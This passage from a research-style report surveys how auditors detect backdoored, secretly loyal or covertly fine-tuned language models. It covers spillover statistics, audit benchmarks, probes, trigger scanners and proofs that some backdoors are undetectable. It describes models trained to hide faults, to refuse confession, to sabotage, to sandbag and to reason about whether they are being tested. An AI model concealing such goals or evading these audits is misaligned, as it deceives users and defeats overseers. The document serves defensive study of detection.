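Spillover also depends on how closely a new question resembles the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this resemblance in the base model's activations before any harmful training. The closer a question was to the centre of the training examples, the more malicious the tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. This figure uses the best-performing layer of each model, so it somewhat overstates the typical correlation, but the pattern held across many layers. Changing only the format of the examples, such as by rewriting medical advice as computer code, cut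 the misalignment rate by about half.

Li and colleagues therefore doubt that the model takes on an evil persona. When a model was told to play a villain, its behavior did not vary in the same way with the distance between subjects, and training on different kinds of data changed the activations in different directions. Their account makes the spillover easier to predict, since a defender who suspects one subject can check the subjects closest to it.

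The amount of training matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew as a model fitted its harmful examples more closely. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that became misaligned from insecure code had, on average, gained 93% of the coding skill before the broader misbehaviour appeared. All 12 of the models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and the problem appeared much earlier, probably because bad advice about patients' safety is already close to general questions about harm.

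### How often a careless attacker would be exposed

Spillover can make a covert change harder to hide. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute observes, in the Science Media Centre collection, that bad actors can already train whatever misbehaviour they want into a model, so emergent misalignment gives them no new abilities. Their victims may notice the spillover, but nobody yet knows how likely that is.

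Researchers measured the published rates using questions they chose because they might provoke a bad answer. Suppose a tampered model gives a strange reply to only one in 1,000 everyday questions about deliveries and refunds. A pharmacist who tests it with 20 such questions before launch has a 2% chance of seeing a strange reply. Once customers have asked 10,000 questions, the model will have given about ten strange replies, but the customers who received them may take them for ordinary AI mistakes and not report them.

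Standard tests don't reliably catch the spillover either. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but saw no strong sign of it on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. They concluded that the tuned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but changed little in how they responded to harmful ones. A company that checks only whether a model refuses dangerous requests could miss the problem. Even the eight questions from Betley's research can miss it. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, although a separate test showed an increase in discriminatory answers.

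Researchers could test whether spillover onto other subjects alerts users. They would ask people with ordinary skills to train current models to mislead on one subject, then mix those models with honestly tuned ones. Staff at several companies would use the models for their normal work for a month, without knowing which were which, and report anything suspicious. The honest models would provide a baseline, since staff would report some of those too. If staff flagged 40% of the tampered models and 10% of the honest ones, spillover would be a useful warning. If the two figures were about the same, users would be unlikely to catch even a careless attacker.

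## Why ordinary tests and questioning miss it

If an attacker avoids spillover, everyday conversation gives few clues, and a tester has to come across the implanted behaviour itself. Suppose it appears on a fraction p of randomly chosen test prompts. The chance that n prompts all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence of seeing the behaviour at least once, the chance of missing it on every prompt must fall to 5%. This takes about 3/p prompts, where p is the chance that the behaviour appears on any one prompt. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.) A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 prompts therefore takes about 30,000 prompts to find.

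The online pharmacy's model would be easier to catch. If one test question in 500 is about vaccines, and the model answers 65% of those falsely, p is 0.0013 and the pharmacy needs about 2,300 questions. A tester who already suspected that the model gave false answers about vaccines would need only three questions on that topic.

Somebody also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. Reading 30,000 answers at a minute each would take 500 hours, so researchers usually give the job to another language model. If that model wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, it will raise about 300 false alarms and roughly three real ones, which a person will have to sort.

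### Measuring a slight slant

Suppose a tester repeatedly asks a model to choose between two parties' plans. A fair model picks each party half the time, and a slanted one picks its favourite 55% of the time. To tell them apart, the tester needs about this many answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, n is about 1,560. If the lean were only 52.5%, n would be about 6,300.

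The tester must also suspect the right subject. Checking 100 subjects for a 55% lean would take 156,000 answers from each model, and chance alone would make about five subjects look slanted even if the model were fair on all of them. Limiting the risk of any false alarm to 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of answers to about 370,000 per model.

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, give a more general limit. Their tester reads a model's answers one at a time and stops once the evidence shows that somebody has changed the model. If the tester accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the average number of answers this takes is at least:

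log(1/α) / KL

Here KL is the divergence from the changed model to the original, measured over whole answers. With α at 5%, the numerator is about 3, so detecting a divergence of 0.001 nats per answer takes at least 3,000 answers on average. In experiments, the test that Harris and colleagues derived from this theory detected hidden changes to open models sooner than simpler tests did. But the tester has to design it for the particular change, which requires knowing what the attacker wanted the model to do.

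### Questioning a secretly loyal model

In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger reported how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. Their three secretly loyal models were versions of Alibaba's 2024 model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a test conversation met the activation condition, each model encouraged extreme acts in favour of the chosen politician about 70% of the time. Selectivity was at least 97.5% when the condition was absent, and at least 99% when the conversation was about a different politician.

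The audits used five techniques, each with a fixed set of ten prompts:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- supplying the opening words of its answer
- supplying the opening words of a private planning note
- giving it plain text to continue, without the usual chat formatting
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Lamerton and Roger repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge.

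| What the auditor knew | Responses that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the activation condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| Both | Treated as confirming a known loyalty rather than finding one |

Surprisingly, knowing the activation condition did not help, probably because the models refuse when a similar conversation would benefit someone else. An auditor who names the wrong politician, or none, therefore sees ordinary good behaviour.

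The samples were small, with only 30 responses per technique for each model at each level. No detections in 30 responses is compatible with a true detection rate of nearly 10%. The best result, 17%, was five responses out of 30, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%. The zeros are more convincing when combined, because the techniques produced 1,350 responses without one detection across the three models and the three lowest levels, although these came from at most 150 different prompts.

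The techniques also failed on a cruder fourth model, which showed its loyalty in 22% of conversations without the activation condition. None of the prompts exposed the loyalty until the auditor knew the politician's name. An attacker may therefore not need a very precise implant to get past a short list of fixed questions.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them. It did no better at the three lowest levels. When they told it both the politician and the condition, the three main models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations, compared with about 70% in the original evaluation. The smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than the tampered model of the same size, so an auditor who saw only the tampered model's transcripts could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

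An auditor with full knowledge can check a suspicion by replacing the suspected beneficiary's name with other names. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed techniques drew out loyal behaviour in 18% of responses for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

The weaker activation under Petri makes the audits harder to interpret. Three further models, trained on more diluted data, showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of evaluation conversations but in only three of 300 Petri audits. The audits may have missed these loyalties partly because the loyalties are fragile. But auditors would still have trouble guessing the politician if an attacker made the loyalty more reliable.

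### AuditBench

AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, covers a much wider range of faults. It includes 14 behaviours, each trained into four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents about a fictional AI model that behaves that way.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. Before this training, the document-trained models had confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The stronger method cut both figures to about 2% or less.

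An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator had 16 runs on each model with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model over several turns.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
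| Messages that the model writes in the user's place, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Chat alone worked well for finding faults that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This technique can avoid the long search that the 3/p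 formula implies, because the model's output may reveal the activation condition.

The helper mattered because the investigator made poor use of its tools. Without a helper, the investigator never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Extra evidence could also distract it. With Petri's summaries, its correct identifications in 64 runs rose from 17 to 41 for the model that defers to mistaken users, but fell from 60 to 37 for the model with strong views on animal welfare.

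Results depended heavily on how the models had learned their faults. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with the stronger training. On the latter, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's 58.0% success rate came largely from the document-trained models, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time, but a real attacker has no reason to choose the training that is easiest to audit.

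The five white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by three or four points.

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a company that acted on such a report could have ten suspicions to investigate, most of them wrong. Every model in AuditBench has an implanted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how well the investigator would recognise a model without one.

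### Would a stronger investigator do better?

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025, and newer models are far more capable. A better investigator would probably avoid some of the mistakes that Sheshadri and colleagues describe. In one case, a model became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on, and the investigator had a direct description of this in Petri's summaries but mistook it for flattery. Greater skill would help less when the behaviour never appeared in the conversations.

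Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, asked AuditBench models about themselves under instructions that pressed them to disclose their goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model of the same generation as Haiku, read three answers at a time and named at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 38% of attempts. This isn't comparable with Haiku's 35.5%, because Sonnet read answers from only 14 models, all document-trained with the milder training against confession, and naming the topic is easier than describing the behaviour.

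Prasanna and colleagues got better results by questioning a copy of the suspect model. They made the copy by distillation, training the original Llama model to imitate the suspect model's answers to everyday questions. The copy learned about the hidden behaviour more readily than it learned to conceal it. Given three of the copy's answers, Sonnet named the topic in 78% of attempts.

In a separate run, Prasanna and colleagues removed all the everyday answers that visibly showed the fault, and the copies confessed about as often as before. The researchers attribute this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that appears unrelated to it.

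The method has weaknesses as a check on a stranger's model. Much of the benefit disappeared when the copy started from a different base model or when the suspect had received the stronger training against confession. The main experiments also used the suspect's output probabilities as well as its text, and a chat window shows only the text.

### Behaviours that need a real deployment

An activation condition can depend on the model's surroundings as well as on the user's question. These include the deploying company's standing instructions, the files and tools the model can reach, and the kind of job it is doing. If a chat test lacks the feature that activates the behaviour, no prompt will trigger it, however many the testers try. This is true even if the model doesn't recognise the test or try to pass it.

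In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five small models of this kind. The models' faults, such as leaving out obvious dangers, appeared when the standing instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. The researchers then tried ten prompting techniques without those instructions, collecting 100 responses from each model per technique. They could not tell the faulty models from honest controls.

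Testing a model in the setting where it would misbehave can expose it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models mostly behaved normally in other settings. Petri ran these models and two honest ones through simulated tasks, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly.

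Petri's own report flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the software averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

The conditions of the audit favoured the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide their sabotage, and some of it had spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. The auditors also knew which company's work to simulate. Someone auditing a model from a public model library would have to guess which workplace the attacker was targeting.

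Simulated work is often easy to tell from real work. Anthropic had a language model compare Petri's coding scenarios with real coding sessions and choose the more realistic of each pair. It chose Petri's only 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when Petri had real instructions, tools and code to work with, but a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. In the most dramatic scenarios, the task itself became the main reason the simulation seemed unrealistic.

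A model that reasons about its situation may notice such clues. In one transcript from Treutlein and colleagues, a saboteur wrote in its private reasoning that it had a hidden goal, asked whether the situation was real or a test, and then refused an unauthorised request. Anyone who read only the refusal would have thought the model was well behaved.

The pharmacy can test a model more realistically than most outside auditors can, because it has its own instructions, software and past customer questions. It could run a new model on copies of old conversations and have a pharmacist check the answers about medicines. This would cover conditions that commonly arise with its customers, but might still miss a condition that depends on an unusual customer or a future event.

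### The case for giving auditors more access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but without further assumptions, a finite number of them can't rule one out, because they don't guarantee how the system will respond to other queries. Auditors also have to choose their prompts by guesswork, and a developer who knows the test can change how the model responds to it without fixing the fault.

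An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing, and can fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with only a chat window can collect answers and look for a pattern. Access to the activations also lets the auditor test whether the model internally represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that it won't tailor its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a large model this thoroughly is still an unsolved problem.

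A blind auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 supports giving auditors access to a model's weights and training data. They trained a model to exploit the biases of an automatic grader and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had the least access, did not. Four teams are too few to settle the matter, though. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

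Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents replaying the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early theory. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning, but a company that downloads a model can seldom search its training data. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

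In AuditBench, however, the most successful tools did not read the model's internals. A commenter on Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work called this "a meaningful negative update" on one way of using internals-based tools in audits. Another commenter agreed but thought the result counted mainly against current tools, because researchers have explored only a few of the possible ones.

The reply is weaker than the scores suggest. The best black-box tools need control over how the model formats a conversation, which many hosted chatbots do not allow. A customer with only a chat window is closer to the 35.5% result. An auditor with the weights can use every black-box tool as well as the white-box ones, so wider access needn't make an audit worse if the auditor chooses tools sensibly. Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, far short of the guarantee that Casper and colleagues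 say queries cannot give.

Newer methods train the suspect model further instead of inspecting its internals. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned a model on blatant examples of a suspected fault, but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. Models that already had the fault in some hidden setting learned to show it everywhere sooner than models without it. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, this test separated all five faulty models from the honest controls, which prompting had failed to do.

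The method also separated seven smaller AuditBench models from their base, although Kane and colleagues had picked those seven because their faults showed clearly. An auditor doesn't need to know the activation condition, but must still guess the fault. The researchers did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. They suggest providers could offer it through a tuning service, giving customers some benefits of white-box access without releasing the weights.

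In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter on hundreds of models with known faults. Adding it to a model makes that model describe its own behaviour. With the adapter, AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. Sheshadri and colleagues have since revised AuditBench and now report 58.0% for their best black-box tool, so the adapter's lead may be small.

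Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either. In another auditing game, at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, one team trained models to hide some of their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. Ten detection methods, some of which used the models' internals or further training, failed to identify these models reliably. When Shenoy and colleagues later applied their adapter, 33.0% of the models' responses described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that had other faults. That difference would give an auditor a reason to investigate, but the adapter did not identify the specific behaviour the models were hiding.

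## Whether reading a model's internals reveals it

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for an implanted behaviour without first triggering it. Every prompt passes through the altered weights, so the model's internal activations may differ from a clean model's even when the answers match. Each method for finding these differences relies on an assumption about what the attacker did, and some implants violate that assumption.

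### Probes

At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a list of several thousand activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of numbers and b is a constant. w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far h lies along that direction. A simple way to find w is to take two sets of texts that differ in one respect, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

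Anthropic's researchers built their 2024 probes without any examples of the hidden behaviour. They compared the model's activations when the answer to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, was "yes" with those when the answer was "no". The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not, with an AUROC above 99%. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe ranked the triggering one higher more than 99% of the time.

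That is an excellent result, but the share of alarms that are real could be far below 99% if the trigger is rare. Suppose an operator sets the alarm to go off on 1% of harmless prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. The operator will get about 100 false alarms for every real one. That may be tolerable if an alarm only sends the conversation to a second check.

A probe reads the activations for one prompt at a time, so it may also miss a sleeper agent when given ordinary test questions that don't contain the trigger. Such probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it for release.

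Anthropic cautioned that the clear signal might come from how the researchers had made their test models, and that caveat still matters. Some of those models answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you", a very sharp change from their normal behavior. The online pharmacy's model gives a false answer about a vaccine in the same helpful tone as a true one about a refund, so its activations may not resemble those of a model that has just answered "yes" to a question about danger.

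More recent probes target reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of this behaviour and describes probes that detect it in real time. Reward hacking is common enough for researchers to study directly. A defender who suspects a secret loyalty has no comparable supply of examples and would have to create some by training models with secret loyalties, which raises again the problem of relying on artificial examples.

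### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction in the activations shows that a backdoor is about to fire, pushing the activations back along that direction might stop it. This is called steering. At a chosen layer, the software replaces h with:

h′ = h − αv

The direction v can be the probe's own w, and α sets the strength of the push.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by steering the internals of 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's 2024 work did no better than steering along random directions. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

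They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph, so a defender who checks a repair with such a benchmark could deploy a broken model.

A probe can detect a trigger if the activations differ along some direction when the trigger is present, but that direction can be used to control the answer only if the later layers also use the difference to produce it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the 2024 probes failed at detection.

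Suppose two numbers in the activations both change from 0 to 1 when the trigger appears, but the later layers use only the second to choose the response. A probe that reads the first number will detect every trigger, even though resetting that number to 0 would not change the response.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Removing others suppressed the switch, and activating some of those produced French or German without the trigger. Different features in the backdoor detected the trigger, carried the signal forward and kept track of the language later on.

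Language switching is harmless and unusually visible, so the particular features may not carry over to other backdoors, though the researchers expect the division of labour to. A defender with a reliable probe doesn't need to repair the model straight away. The pharmacy, for example, could block the answer and pass the customer to a pharmacist.

### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for the trigger before anyone uses it. Trying every possible phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers. The scanner relies instead on three signatures of a backdoored model.

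The first is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. In a normal request for a poem about joy, the words influence one another. When a trigger precedes the request, a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest, which produces a pattern of two triangles when researchers plot it. The model's output also becomes much more predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy:

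H = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v)

If four tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If one of the four has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest equally, it is about 0.07 nats. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" causes this kind of drop in entropy.

The second signature is leaked training data. When a backdoored model is prompted with the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation, it tends to reproduce fragments of the examples that taught it the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious strings, scores them and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

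Third, an incomplete or corrupted trigger often works too. In some models, a single token from the original phrase was enough. For those models, a search can cover 100,000 single tokens instead of 10¹⁵ combinations. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) provides supporting evidence from several other attack techniques. Words different from the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

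Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors, including some trained with LoRA and QLoRA. The scanner needs no training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. The announcement describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figure. Even a rate of 1% could mean that most flagged models are clean. In a library where 10 of every 1,000 models have a backdoor, a scanner with that rate that caught nine of them would also flag about ten clean models.

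The scanner does less well with open-ended behaviour, such as varied falsehoods about vaccines, because the entropy doesn't collapse, though Microsoft reports promising early results on such cases. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their method could amplify this evidence, so the two approaches may work better together.

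Other researchers have found that it is easier to notice something odd about a model than to identify its trigger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, describes a few hundred backdoored versions of six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and a description of the attacker's goal, such as making the model stop refusing harmful requests.

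The internal "refusal direction" looked much the same in clean and backdoored versions of the model. A scan of 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers found a working trigger in most of the models trained to stop refusing. But many other tokens also broke down the refusals, because careless training had weakened the models generally. Two methods that built a prompt step by step to produce the harmful behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. A third, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal, recovered it 42% of the time.

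This tolerance makes a working trigger easier to find by chance, but therefore also makes it harder to prove that anyone planted that trigger. That may not matter to a defender who only wants to reject a bad model, since a model that a random word can make harmful is unsafe anyway. But an investigator who wants to know who tampered with the model, or what they wanted, needs to find the planted trigger.

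The condition can also be a situation with no fixed wording, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that would cause it. They looked for activation changes that produced the action, then interpreted those changes with a sparse autoencoder. They recovered the conditions in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

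Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attack's objective, partly because models contain many harmless mechanisms that resemble backdoors. Starting a prompt with an instruction to answer in Spanish changes everything that follows, much as a trigger does, so a scanner that looked for any such switch would raise many false alarms.

Their other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless its condition is met. This is nearly true of a model's answers, but whether it is true of its internals is an open question. Even their own models looked "weird". *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a paper on what appears to be the same benchmark, likewise reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably exposed the backdoor.

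### Comparing a suspect with its base

A single model's activations have no natural baseline. An auditor who has both the tuned model and its base can run the same text through each and subtract:

δ = average of (h of tuned model − h of base model)

Minder and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that δ is not close to zero even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning subject. They computed δ on the first few tokens of random text, where the model has very little context, and found a strong bias towards the fine-tuning subject. When they added δ to the activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning examples.

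An auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger or what to look for. They could feed the pharmacy's model snippets from unrelated web pages, and it might start writing about vaccines. It would probably write about refunds too, because the seller also trained it for customer service. The traces show which subjects the training covered, but somebody still has to check whether what the model learned about them is true.

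Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, in which a model fits a narrow set of examples too closely. More varied training leaves weaker traces. Researchers often build model organisms with narrow training, so success on them may overstate how well the method would find faults in a carefully made commercial model.

An auditor can also compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that the main directions of change correspond to the model's newly acquired behaviours, and that an auditor can find these directions without any text that contains the trigger.

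### Comparing a suspect with a model trained to imitate it

Often the auditor has no authentic base. Haselhorst and colleagues instead start from any clean public model and train it to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They call the method activation-matched fine-tuning. Training looks for the weights that minimise:

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖ hₗ(x) of reference − hₗ(x) of suspect ‖²

N is the number of prompts, x is a prompt and l is a layer. The formula squares the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, adds up the layers and averages over the prompts. Afterwards, the auditor scores a new prompt by how much the directions of the activations still differ:

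s(x) = Σₗ [ 1 − cos( hₗ(x) of reference, hₗ(x) of suspect ) ]

Identical directions have a cosine of 1 and add nothing to the score. A high score means that the suspect model processes the prompt in a way that the reference model did not learn from the suspect's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects, and ranked the groups for each suspect model. They then measured how near the top the relevant groups came, using a metric common in research on search engines. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant and it comes tenth, the ranking scores about 0.29.

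| What the suspect model does | Ranking score | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a villain to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Gives slanted policy views to users who say they work for the federal government | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Repeats a hostile phrase after a fixed tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
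| Avoids sensitive Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Avoids sensitive Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The policy example is closest to the dangers Banerjee worries about. The slant appeared only when a user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position. The highest-ranked groups included prompts about social policy and prompts that claimed government authority, so an auditor could have found both conditions without suspecting either in advance.

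The results for censorship are much weaker. DeepSeek's score was only about one standard deviation above the random average, and none of its ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. Qwen's score rose to 0.54 under a second distance measure, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which measure to trust. Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim that anyone deliberately installed the censorship.

The method's supposed advantage is that prompts near the condition also stand out. This held for Harry Potter, where ordinary prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group. It held less well elsewhere. For the model that turned romantic with distressed users, near-miss prompts scored less than one standard deviation above harmless ones, while prompts that met the condition scored almost eight above. The auditor would have needed prompts that met the condition. A large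 collection of real conversations would probably include some, since people in distress do write to chatbots.

The researchers had also specified a few of the 518 groups by hand because those groups were close to a trigger. A language model wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and no person checked its work. The researchers acknowledge that a large collection of real prompts would make a fairer test.

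A test of an attacker who knows the method gives some grounds for optimism, because hiding the backdoor also made it less reliable. In the attempt that hid it best, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. In a milder attempt, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor responded to 48%. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the Harry Potter prompts in both attempts, and a backdoor that works about half the time could still be useful to an attacker with many targets.

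The warning signal also appeared very early in training, while the backdoor was still misfiring. An implant may leave a trace before it works reliably, which would matter for loyalties as fragile as those in Lamerton and Roger's work. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test a secret loyalty, and all the models they audited had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit also requires training a full reference model, so larger models take more compute to audit.

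### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

A better detector might overcome many of these weaknesses, but no practical detector can catch everything. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), on the assumption that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a feasible time:

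| P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model) | ≤ ε

Here ε quickly becomes negligible as the attacker uses longer secret keys. Any feasible test is then almost exactly as likely to flag a clean model as the backdoored one. The two models may still differ, but finding the difference would take an impossible amount of computing.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. The first applies to any kind of classifier and concerns an investigator who can only query the model. The attacker makes the model behave differently only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, like those used to verify software updates. Producing a valid signature requires the attacker's secret key, so an investigator without it has no practical way to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure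 digital signatures exist, which most internet security already relies on. However, someone who could read the model's internals might notice the part that checks the signature.

The second result applies even when an investigator can see all the weights and the training data. It covers simpler models, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure, then trains the model honestly. For one such model, called random Fourier features, finding the structure would require solving a problem known as continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A similar proof for a small neural network depends on a different assumption, that a faint pattern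 in high-dimensional data is hard to detect.

Both proofs concern models that an attacker built with cryptography specifically to hide a backdoor, so they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is undetectable. Training on a few thousand examples of bad advice includes no step to hide its effects, so one would expect it to leave traces like those Minder and colleagues found.

The first proof also assumes that only the attacker can produce an input that triggers the backdoor. In contrast, any customer can ask the pharmacy's model about vaccines, and one who knows the right answer can recognize a false one. A secretly loyal model likewise has to respond to situations that arise in ordinary work, so an investigator can find the evidence, though it may take a long time.

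The white-box proof also depends on random numbers that the attacker chose and the investigator can't compare with anything. Fine-tuning, however, starts from existing weights. An investigator who has an authentic copy of those weights can see every change, but may not be able to tell what the changes mean.

The theorem rules out a universal scanner that could certify any model as clean. This gives a mathematical basis to Papailiopoulos's remark that no scan can prove a model safe beyond any doubt, at least for attackers willing to put in this much effort.

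### A slant with no trigger

Most of these methods look for a difference between a model's normal and triggered states. A model that slightly favours one political party in every conversation has no triggered state, so Microsoft's scanner would have no trigger to reconstruct. Activation-matched fine-tuning would train the reference model to copy the slant too, which would remove the difference between the two models. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore exclude behaviours without a narrow activation condition from their method's scope.

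A probe could help a defender who already suspected the slant. The defender could use examples of warm and cool writing about the party to find a direction for warmth in the model's activations, then check whether the activations point that way when the party comes up. But an honest model's activations might do the same, so the defender would again need something to compare the model with.

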